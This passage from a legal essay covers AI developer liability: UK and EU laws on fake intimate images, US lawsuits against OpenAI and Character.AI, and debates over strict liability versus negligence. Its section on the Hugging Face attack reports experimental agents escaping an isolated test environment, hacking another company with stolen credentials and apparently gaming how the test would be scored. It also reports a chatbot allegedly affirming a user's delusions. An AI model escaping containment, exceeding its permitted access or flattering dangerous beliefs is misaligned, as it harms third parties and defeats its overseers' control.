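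The answer may also change over time. On launch day, a company might be surprised by what customers do with its model. Two weeks later, it will have learned of the harm from the news, and a reasonable person may judge it differently if it still supplies the model unchanged.

Section 66I cannot apply to what Grok did in January, because the offence did not yet exist. If the same thing happened today, a paywall alone would be a poor defence. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, reports that X has since said it took further measures to address the problem. A prosecutor would ask why a company in that position had not taken such measures before the launch.

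| | Range of uses | Who makes the harmful thing | Control after supply | Cutting off the harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing app | One, almost always harmful | The system, from the user's photograph | Yes, if the seller runs the service | Easy, by withdrawing the app |
| Traditional photo editor | Many kinds of editing | The user, with some skill | Little | Impossible without stopping ordinary editing |
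| Grok on X | Very wide | The system, at the user's request | Yes, as the paywall showed | Largely possible, by blocking requests and checking pictures |
| Image model with open weights | Many kinds of picture | The system, at the user's request | None over copies already made | Partial before release, and others may undo it |

Fake intimate images are easier to block than ransomware written by a chatbot, because software can often recognise a naked body in a picture. But it cannot tell whether the person consented, so a developer that blocks all realistic nudes of real people will refuse a performer who wants pictures of herself as well as anyone who has stolen a photograph from a classmate's profile. Refusing the performer is a small loss compared with blocking all file encryption, so it is reasonable to expect more from image safeguards.

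Someone who alters a downloaded open-weight model to make fake nudes has adapted a thing for that use and commits the offence personally. The original developer can take precautions only before release, such as removing nude pictures from the training data. The Act does not specify whether those precautions would amount to "all reasonable steps" if the developer knew that others could easily reverse them. A strict court might decide that keeping the model on the developer's own servers was also a reasonable step.

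### Child abuse images and the words "made or adapted"

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence for tools for making sexual images of children. It prohibits making or adapting a thing to create such images, and possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted" for that use. The maximum sentence is five years. The section was not yet in force in July 2026.

Section 72 is harsher than section 66I in several ways. Possession alone is a crime, and there is no defence of having taken all reasonable steps, although suppliers can avoid conviction by proving that they did not know what the thing was and had no reason to suspect it. But section 72 is probably narrower for general-purpose systems. Guilt for supplying depends on why somebody built or altered the thing, whereas under section 66I it also depends on the supplier's purpose in supplying it.

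Suppose a developer releases a general image model, and a criminal further trains a copy on abuse images. The criminal has adapted the model and is guilty, as is anyone who knowingly keeps the altered copy. Even if the original developer learns that people are using the unaltered version to make abuse images and does nothing, it is hard to argue that it "made or adapted" the model for that use, because it made the model for other purposes. The law may therefore do less about careless developers of general systems when the victims are children than when they are adults, although making or possessing the images is a crime in any case.

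Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, tried to close this gap. She said the government had deliberately narrowed her earlier proposal to cover only files created exclusively for child abuse images. Her new amendment would have required providers of online services, including large language models, to assess the risk that people would use them to create such images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on how to reduce it.

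Lord Hanson replied for the government that this would duplicate existing regulation and could create legal uncertainty. The bill already contained a defence for authorised people who test models for these harms, since a tester who produced an abuse image would otherwise risk prosecution. Kidron answered that developers would be allowed to test but not required to. The Lords rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121.

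Lord Pannick, a barrister, had supported the amendment, arguing that a legal duty to assess the risk would help parents who sued a company for damages. American courts are already considering a civil claim over Grok's images, in *St. Clair v. X.AI*.

### Ofcom's investigation and the gap for chatbots

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom to fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to block a site in Britain.

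Ofcom had reached no finding against X by 14 October, nine months later. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content and planned another update before the end of the year. It had also discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding.

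The investigation exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act, which mainly regulates search engines, pornography services and sites where users share material with one another. If a man uses Grok to undress a colleague in a photo and Grok posts the picture on X, other users can see it, so X's duties apply. If he makes the same picture alone in the separate Grok app, the Act generally covers it only if it is pornographic, and then the provider's duty is to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

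The gap exists because the Act depends on how material reaches people, and a private conversation with a chatbot fits none of its main categories. It has little to do with how many tasks Grok can perform. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has fewer such difficulties. It opened an investigation of X and xAI, and is examining whether Grok had appropriate safeguards against making harmful images from personal data.

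On 2 March the government proposed a power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Hanson said their providers would have to assess the risk of illegal material and protect users from it. Kidron welcomed the proposal but said officials had told her the power would apply only to chatbots, which would leave out other generative models.

### The European Union's ban

The European Union has gone further in identifying the problem that general-purpose systems pose. It amended its AI Act in July 2026, and since 2 December the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or certain fake intimate images of real people. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) explains that the ban on intimate images covers realistic pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit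 activities, if the person has not explicitly consented.

A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can break the rule in two ways, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026):

- Intended purpose: the provider means the system to generate such material, as the maker of an undressing app does.
- Missing safeguards: the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the provider lacks reasonable technical safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people report.

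The rule on missing safeguards applies to a general image model regardless of the purpose for which the developer supplies it. The word "reproducible" appears to protect a developer whose model produces one forbidden picture through an elaborate trick that nobody can repeat. It would not have protected Grok's developer, because Grok routinely produced such pictures on request. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* says the ban also covers deployers, the businesses and other organisations that use an AI system, if they use it to create this material.

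Under the European Parliament's March position, described in its *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the ban on undressing systems would not have applied to a system whose safeguards stopped users from creating the images. The final version keeps this idea but makes the lack of safeguards part of the prohibition itself. It therefore seems that the authorities would have to show that a general system's safeguards were inadequate, whereas in England the supplier has to prove that they were good enough.

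The duty to correct reported misuse suits a company that runs its own service, because it can change a filter after the first complaint. A developer of open weights can correct the next version but not the copies people already have. If the EU's rule requires more than correcting the next version, it will be very difficult to release a capable image model openly in Europe.

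## Lawsuits against AI developers: product, speech or the user's own act

People harmed by an AI system usually have to sue for compensation themselves. In the United States, their suits rest mostly on tort law, the general rules on when one person must pay for another's loss. The Supreme Court's decision in Cox does not control these suits because it concerned copyright. To win in negligence, the person suing must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if it was careful.

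AI developers now face many lawsuits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from one period in October. In most suits against AI developers, no court has yet tested the allegations.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Someone hurt by an exploding kettle can often win a lawsuit by proving that the kettle was defective, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Someone who loses money on an accountant's bad advice normally has to prove carelessness, because advice is a service. A chatbot is mass-produced software, which makes it like a product, but its output often looks like advice.

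American courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In a 1991 case, two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, picked and ate a poisonous species, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which pilots use more like a compass. It also suggested that software might count as a product, as charts do, when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

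Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on the company's chatbot app, Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the company had designed the characters to seem like real people, failed to check users' ages and exposed a child to sexual conversations. The company answered that its app was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred a claim over the characters' words.

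Judge Anne Conway allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in a conversation. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

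The case never reached trial because Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and other courts need not follow it.

Judge Conway's distinction is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that helps somebody plan a crime. An age check is clearly part of an app's design, but if a chatbot explains which weapon to use, the complaint is about the explanation. The victim's lawyers can argue that the defect was a missing filter, but they could say the same about almost any harmful sentence, and if judges always agreed, the exception for ideas would disappear.

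In three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The answer is likely to vary between jurisdictions, and the argument is likely to last for years, according to the National Law Review.

The European Union has settled much of this by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive classes software as a product, and the preamble says this includes AI systems, whether downloaded or used online. The new rules cover products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

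A claimant under the directive must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. That should help people suing over AI, since the evidence is usually inside the developer's systems.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used solely for work do not count. A hospital could not use the directive to recover its losses from ransomware written by a chatbot, though a patient injured in the disruption might try to claim. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

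The preamble also says that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. European judges may therefore face the same difficulty as Judge Conway when the only thing wrong with a chatbot is what it told somebody.

### Whose words and pictures are they?

American websites have a further defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Facebook.

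Congress passed the law after a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for its users' messages because it moderated them. Under that ruling, a service that tried to remove abuse faced more legal risk than one that ignored it.

The protection covers only information provided by "another" content provider, and the statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. A forum stores messages that its users write, but a chatbot may compose five hundred words from a ten-word prompt, which makes it hard for the developer to deny being responsible at least in part. The developer has a better case if the chatbot only corrected a user's spelling or quoted a web page word for word.

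Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She told Fortune (2026) that X users had used Grok to turn pictures from her profile into sexualised images, including some that showed her as a minor. Her claims included defective design, defective marketing and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

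Her complaint argues that Section 230 does not protect xAI because "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation" (The Verge, 2026). This seems right for a picture that Grok both made and posted, because the naked body came from neither the user's photograph nor the instruction. The result would probably be different if somebody made a fake nude with another company's software and uploaded it to X, because X would only be storing it.

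No court appears to have ruled on St. Clair's argument, because much of the dispute has been about which court should hear the case. In January, a federal judge refused her request for immediate orders against xAI and asked why the case should not move to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). xAI sued her in Texas, claiming she broke its terms of service by suing in New York (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* summarises that case).

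By July the judge had decided to transfer St. Clair's case to Texas and had refused to pause the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene, as Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). But a California judge refused to pause a proposed class action by other women or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

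The dispute over terms of service shows another difference between hammer makers and AI companies. A hammer maker has no contract with most people who use its hammers, but an online company can require every user to agree on where to sue it. That agreement does not obviously bind a woman who never used the service but whose photograph someone else uploaded.

Defamation suits raise the question of authorship most directly, because a defendant is normally liable only for a statement that it published. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to get a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed. He sued over allegedly false statements by Google's AI. A developer can still win even if it is the author of the statement. OpenAI defeated a radio host's defamation claim in Georgia in 2025, partly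 because the judge thought a reasonable reader would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact.

A developer that relies on both Section 230 and its own right to free speech is in an awkward position, because it has to say that the words came from somebody else and also that they are its own. It can avoid some of the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, and American procedure allows a defendant to make inconsistent arguments. In one of the Florida State suits, a widow has replied that free speech cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

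### Does the user's crime break the chain?

Even if a developer is responsible for a system's words, the claimant has to show that those words caused the injury. The court asks whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable enough to hold the developer responsible. Courts often decide that a careless act was not the legal cause of an injury if someone else's crime came in between.

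There is an important exception for harm that a safeguard was meant to prevent. If a hotel knows that a bedroom lock is broken and does nothing, and a thief walks in, the hotel cannot escape liability just by blaming the thief, because the lock was there to keep thieves out. AI developers plainly expect some requests for help with violence, so the harder question is whether their safeguards were good enough.

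First County Bank sued OpenAI in California in December 2025 as executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself that August. The bank alleges that ChatGPT spent months confirming his delusions, including his belief that his mother was spying on him, and that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of the model he used. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and direct people to real-world support.

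The suit alleges that ChatGPT helped give Soelberg a reason to kill his mother, and it does not depend on the chatbot having taught him how. Comparing ChatGPT to a search engine therefore helps OpenAI less here than it would in a hacking case, because a search engine might have found him pages about surveillance but would not have spent months agreeing with him about his mother. The bank still has to show that he would not have killed her without the chatbot, which is hard to prove about a man who was already deluded. No court appears to have decided that question.

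The Florida State suits are closer to ordinary misuse. The widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and another woman alleges that it encouraged him. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss all three suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The company also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

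The argument about factual information is strongest if the gunman could have found the same facts in a library, and weaker if ChatGPT combined them into a plan or urged him on. This is why the plaintiffs' word "encouraged" matters. If they can prove only that ChatGPT answered ordinary factual questions, OpenAI should probably win.

OpenAI's claim that it could not have known is less convincing in principle, because the conversations took place on a service it controlled. But a company can store a conversation without understanding it, and a question about guns or a crowded building may come from a novelist. The plaintiffs would need to show that a reasonable company would have recognised the danger from these messages.

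American law rarely requires anyone to warn a person whom someone else plans to harm. The best-known exception, from a 1976 California case, applies to psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person. British Columbia is testing a similar idea in Canada. It has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

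In a suit from April 2026, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to create false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes her allegation of uplift, that he could not otherwise have produced such documents at that "volume and speed". OpenAI could reply that people wrote cruel letters long before chatbots, but most people could not convincingly imitate a psychologist's report.

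The EU directive is more favourable to victims on this point. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer may try to recover some of the money from the third party. The victim still has to prove a defect, and a chatbot is not defective merely because a criminal misused it.

Breadth matters less in all these suits than it did in Cox. ChatGPT's millions of harmless conversations do not by themselves defeat a negligence claim, just as a hotel is not excused for a broken lock because the locks on its other rooms work. But they matter when a court considers what else OpenAI could reasonably have done. A filter that blocked every conversation about guns might have stopped one murderer, but it would also have blocked hunters, historians and frightened people asking for help.

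### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing experimental models, agents running on them escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No customer had asked them to do this. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

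Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The central allegation is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta gives several reasons:

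- OpenAI knew that its models could find new security flaws and carry out attacks, and that they behaved unpredictably.
- It deliberately left out or removed some of the safeguards in its public models while it trained and tested the experimental ones.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- It had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

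OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were break-ins, and many may have been minor, but some were serious. The complaint describes agents that gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its passwords and keys (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

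Bonta's main claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public, such as polluting a river. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how safely it ran its tests. He wants a court to order changes, take away the profits from the allegedly risky practices and impose fines of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only 80 incidents, the fines would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement separately, but the orders and the claim on profits are probably a greater threat.

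OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company had cooperated with Bonta's office, but Bonta complains that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. The court has not yet tested either account.

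The reply about other labs may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it is a weak answer on foreseeability, because if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI had good reason to expect it. Common practice also does not settle what counts as reasonable care. In 1932, an American court held that the owners of two tugboats should have fitted them with working radios to receive storm warnings, though few other tugboat owners did.

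The main questions in the other suits hardly arise here. OpenAI had not sold the experimental models, so it does not matter much whether they were products. Nobody else wrote the attack code, and no user committed a crime that might break the chain of causation. Bonta also says in his complaint that the models OpenAI is developing need closer supervision because they are "capable of handling far more varied tasks" than those on the market.

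### California's bar on the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If an AI agent deletes a clinic's records while tidying its computers and the clinic sues, the agent's developer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent, rather than anyone at the company, made the decision.

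The statute removes an excuse but does not make the developer automatically liable. The clinic must still prove the rest of its case, and the developer can still argue that the clinic's own mistake caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it or that another company was more to blame.

The statute may not apply to Bonta's suit, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff and he is suing on behalf of the public. He still attacks the excuse, arguing in the complaint that talk of "rogue" systems has evoked "science fiction fantasies" and hidden a simple failure to run tests safely.

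A federal appeals court took a similar view of agents in a summer 2026 ruling on the main US hacking statute. According to Techdirt, the court said that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" of a computer, although it can be difficult to work out which person. That is a sensible starting point, since an agent cannot pay compensation or go to prison. But criminal law usually also requires a guilty state of mind, and apparently no one at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face.

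Just Security discusses older cases in which prosecutors relied on recklessness instead of intent. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the distracted backup driver. In California, a jury convicted a dog owner of crimes including involuntary manslaughter after her two large dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had previously threatened or attacked people and other animals in about 30 incidents, and she had ignored repeated warnings to muzzle and train them.

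The comparison with the dogs is more worrying for OpenAI because of its 80 losses of control, though it matters how serious those incidents were and how many happened before July. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and Bonta's suit is civil. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some US senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models.

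### A break-in that nobody ordered

| | Range of uses | Who makes the harmful thing | Control after supply | Cutting off the harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's chatbots | Wide, but sold for conversation | The system, in conversation with the user | Yes | Partial, through age checks and filters |
| ChatGPT in the First County Bank suit | Very wide | The user, whose delusions the system allegedly reinforced | Yes | Partial, because many people discuss their fears for good reasons |
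| ChatGPT in the Florida State suits | Very wide | The gunman, allegedly with the system's help | Yes | Partial, because the same facts have lawful uses |
| OpenAI's experimental agents | Very wide | The agents, during OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI had not supplied them and ran them itself | Largely possible, by isolating and monitoring the tests |

The hammer argument at least gives an answer when somebody misuses a chatbot. The extortionist who used Claude Code chose to commit extortion, and the Florida gunman chose to shoot. The argument gives no such answer for the Hugging Face attack, because no person chose to carry it out. OpenAI's staff set the agents a task, and the agents went after Hugging Face on their own, though the company had nothing to do with the task. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

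Calling the agents tools would not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI was their only user. Even if they were more than tools, OpenAI had still built them, removed some of their safeguards and chosen where to run them. It could also have isolated and monitored them more carefully without making ChatGPT less useful to the public, although its research might have gone more slowly.

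## Strict liability or negligence: the dispute over a rule for misuse

Most of the harm in the earlier cases came from people who misused a system that a developer had supplied, although no customer took part in the Hugging Face attack. A developer that took too little care to prevent misuse may already be liable in negligence. Some legal scholars consider that too lenient and would impose strict liability instead. Others would protect responsible developers from lawsuits over misuse altogether. The range of uses is central to the dispute, because a rule that works for a single-use product may work badly for one with thousands of uses.

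### The coding tutor

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argues against strict liability for misuse. Under that rule, a developer would owe the victim compensation simply because it had released the model. He gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns to break into databases, then uses the skill to empty a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would refuse to hold the developer strictly liable. He thinks the same about a model that speeds up the sending of email and so helps a criminal spread malicious software.

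The company behind a narrow model, such as one that drives a car, can anticipate most of the ways it might injure someone. A foundation model has too many foreseeable misuses for its developer to do the same. This makes misuse harder to prevent and harder to insure against, because insurers set prices by estimating the number and size of claims. In 2012 California's highest court refused to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable for defects in other companies' finished products, partly because it doubted that anyone could insure against such "unknowable risks and hazards".

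Insurance has failed in this way on a large scale. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes how American liability law had become so unpredictable by the 1980s that vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns struggled to afford insurance or could not get it at all.

However, some risks remain insurable even when a system has a wide range of abilities. A developer with 100 million users may have no idea what next year's frauds will look like, but after a few years an insurer could estimate how many there will be and what they will cost. Risks are harder to insure when they come from a new ability, which has no history of claims, or from a disaster that injures thousands of people at once. Uninsurable losses still occur under a negligence rule, and the victim bears them if the developer was careful.

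Ramakrishnan also argues that many of a general-purpose model's benefits go to people who never pay the developer. Somebody who learns to program from a chatbot may repair free software that millions of people use, while the developer receives only one subscription. Strict liability would charge the developer for all the harm its users did, though it earns only part of the value they create. The developer would therefore refuse some requests that are worth answering. Ramakrishnan's example is a question about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody used the answer for self-harm, it would have good reason to make the model refuse far too often.

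### The Learned Hand formula

Negligence avoids some of these refusals because it compares the harm with the cost of preventing it. The best-known version of the comparison comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who also decided the 1932 case about tugboat radios. In 1947 he had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. It had broken loose and sunk. Hand wrote that the answer depended on three quantities: the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

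B < P × L

Suppose a warehouse has a 1% chance of a $50,000 burglary, and a better lock would prevent it. The expected loss is $500, so the owner is careless to refuse a $300 lock but not a $600 one. If the lock stopped only half of burglaries, it would prevent $250 of expected loss, and even the $300 lock would cost too much.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. But the formula is a useful guide to what "reasonably careful" means when a precaution is burdensome.

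### An invented example: the scanning script

In an invented example, a user pays a developer $1 for a script that scans a network for weaknesses, and the script is worth $1 to the user. Other people gain $20 of safety, because a repaired network can't spread an infection to theirs. One request in 10,000 comes from an intruder, who uses the script to cause $50,000 of damage, so the expected harm per script is $5. The developer can run a 10-cent check on each request, which would halve the misuse without turning away honest users.

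| Per script | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the user | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Safety for other people | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost of the check | None | $0.10 |
| Expected harm | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Gain to society | $16.00 | $18.40 |
| Developer's result under strict liability | Loses $4.00 | Loses $1.60 |
| Developer's result under negligence | Loses $1.50 | Gains $0.90 |

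Under strict liability the developer refuses to supply the script, even though society would gain $16 from it. The check doesn't change that decision, because the developer would still pay $2.60 to earn $1.

Under a negligence rule, the developer has to run the check, since it costs 10 cents and prevents $2.50 of expected harm. A developer that skipped it would owe compensation for the half of the misuse that the check would have stopped, and would lose $1.50 on each script. Once it runs the check, the developer has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining misuse. It therefore runs the check and supplies the script.

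Suppose instead that each misuse causes $5 million of damage, perhaps because the script works on hospital equipment. The expected harm is then $500 per script, or $250 with the check, while the benefits are still only $21. Strict liability would make supplying the script ruinous. Negligence should lead to the same result, because no reasonable developer would supply it. The two rules therefore lead to different results mainly for abilities whose expected harm is greater than what the developer earns but smaller than the total benefit to everyone.

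### Weil's case for strict liability with subsidies

Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. Weil thinks strict liability would be easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

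He also argues that only strict liability would reward developers for inventing better precautions, since negligence requires only well-established ones. In the scanning example, a developer that runs the 10-cent check pays nothing for the other $2.50 of harm, so it has little financial reason to look for a better check. Under strict liability, the developer would save money with every further misuse it prevented. This is a serious advantage of strict liability for AI, where many safety methods are new and unreliable.

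Weil accepts that AI may bring large benefits to outsiders, but would reward developers for them directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. If the government paid $20 for each scanning script, the developer would receive $21, spend $2.60 on the check and the expected damage, and keep $18.40, which equals society's gain. The developer would therefore supply the script and still have a reason to improve the check.

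Ramakrishnan replies that no realistic subsidy would be so precise. A developer with a $1 billion research grant would still lose $1.60 on every scanning script, so it would keep the grant and refuse to write the script. To change that decision, the government would have to set one payment for scanning scripts, another for answers about medicine and others for everything else people ask. He doubts that any legislature will do this soon, or that officials would have the expertise. His reply is persuasive because chatbots have such a wide range of uses that a government cannot set a price for every answer, even though it can pay a vaccine maker for each dose.

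Weil points out that negligence is an imprecise subsidy too, because it lets developers leave some of their costs with other people whether or not they produce outside benefits. If the scanning script made nobody else safer, each sale would cost society $1.60 even with the check. Strict liability would stop the sale, but negligence would stop it only if a court decided that supplying the script at all was careless.

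Courts seldom ask that question about everyday activities. Ramakrishnan's example is a truck driver who takes a much longer route because it is prettier, slightly increasing the danger to pedestrians. Few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for that choice. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil concludes that negligence "has no purchase" when an AI causes harm that no known precaution would have prevented.

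Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court would probably apply similar reasoning to the script that causes $5 million of damage. A court is much less likely to notice a loss of $1.60 per script, so Weil's argument is stronger for small, frequent harms.

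### Abnormally dangerous abilities

Strict liability could cover only some misuses. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that someone who blasts with dynamite must pay for injuries from the rubble even after taking reasonable precautions. The law treats blasting as abnormally dangerous, meaning that it is uncommon and can pose large risks to others even when done carefully. Legislators or judges could apply the same rule only to AI abilities that make a model's release abnormally dangerous. The developer of a model that could design new viruses by itself would then face strict liability, but the developer of the coding tutor would not.

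Existing law makes this difficult for judges. They have usually applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A gun shop is not strictly liable for a shooting, because the danger comes from misuse of the gun. Under an influential restatement of American tort law, a common activity cannot count as abnormally dangerous. As more companies release models with strong hacking abilities, supplying such a model may become too common to qualify. A legislature could remove both obstacles.

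A strict liability rule for misuse would still have to specify which abilities it covers. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack a power network by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code and one that can find flaws in simple code. Nothing in the abilities themselves shows where to draw the line. The important difference is how much harm each is likely to cause, which a court would consider in a negligence case anyway. He adds that even an ability to attack computers may be worth releasing if it helps defenders more than criminals.

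| | Range of uses | Who makes the harmful thing | Control after supply | Cutting off the harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tutor | Very wide, because programming has many uses | The user, with skills learned from the system | None over what the user has learned | Impossible without refusing to teach |
| Scanning script | One task, useful to defenders and intruders | The system writes the script and the user breaks in | None over the script | Partial, through the 10-cent check |
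| Model that can carry out a whole attack | Very wide, including one highly dangerous ability | The system, at the user's request | Yes, unless the weights are open | Partial, because defenders need similar abilities |

Legislatures regularly draw rough lines around explosives and poisons, so the difficulty of drawing one here is not decisive. The objection about defenders is more important, but it applies much more to hacking than to designing viruses. A narrow strict liability rule for the most dangerous biological abilities would therefore discourage little that is useful. It might also change little about which models a careful developer releases, because releasing such a model without very strong safeguards would probably be negligent anyway. The rule would mainly help victims, who would not have to prove carelessness.

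### Ball's shield for certified developers

Ball thinks courts are the wrong place to set standards for developers whose customers misuse their models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines a world where people have no higher reasoning until someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence. If whoever sold the water were liable for everything people did with their intelligence, he argues, soon nobody would sell it.

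Ball's alternative is voluntary private oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that joined and met the standards could not be sued in tort for harm from its customers' misuse, though it would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body was negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose the protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body.

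The shield would cover only misuse by others. A developer would still be liable if a model escaped during its own tests and injured someone, so the plan would not have protected OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Ball would also accept weaker versions, such as one that covered only incidents with less than $500 million of property damage.

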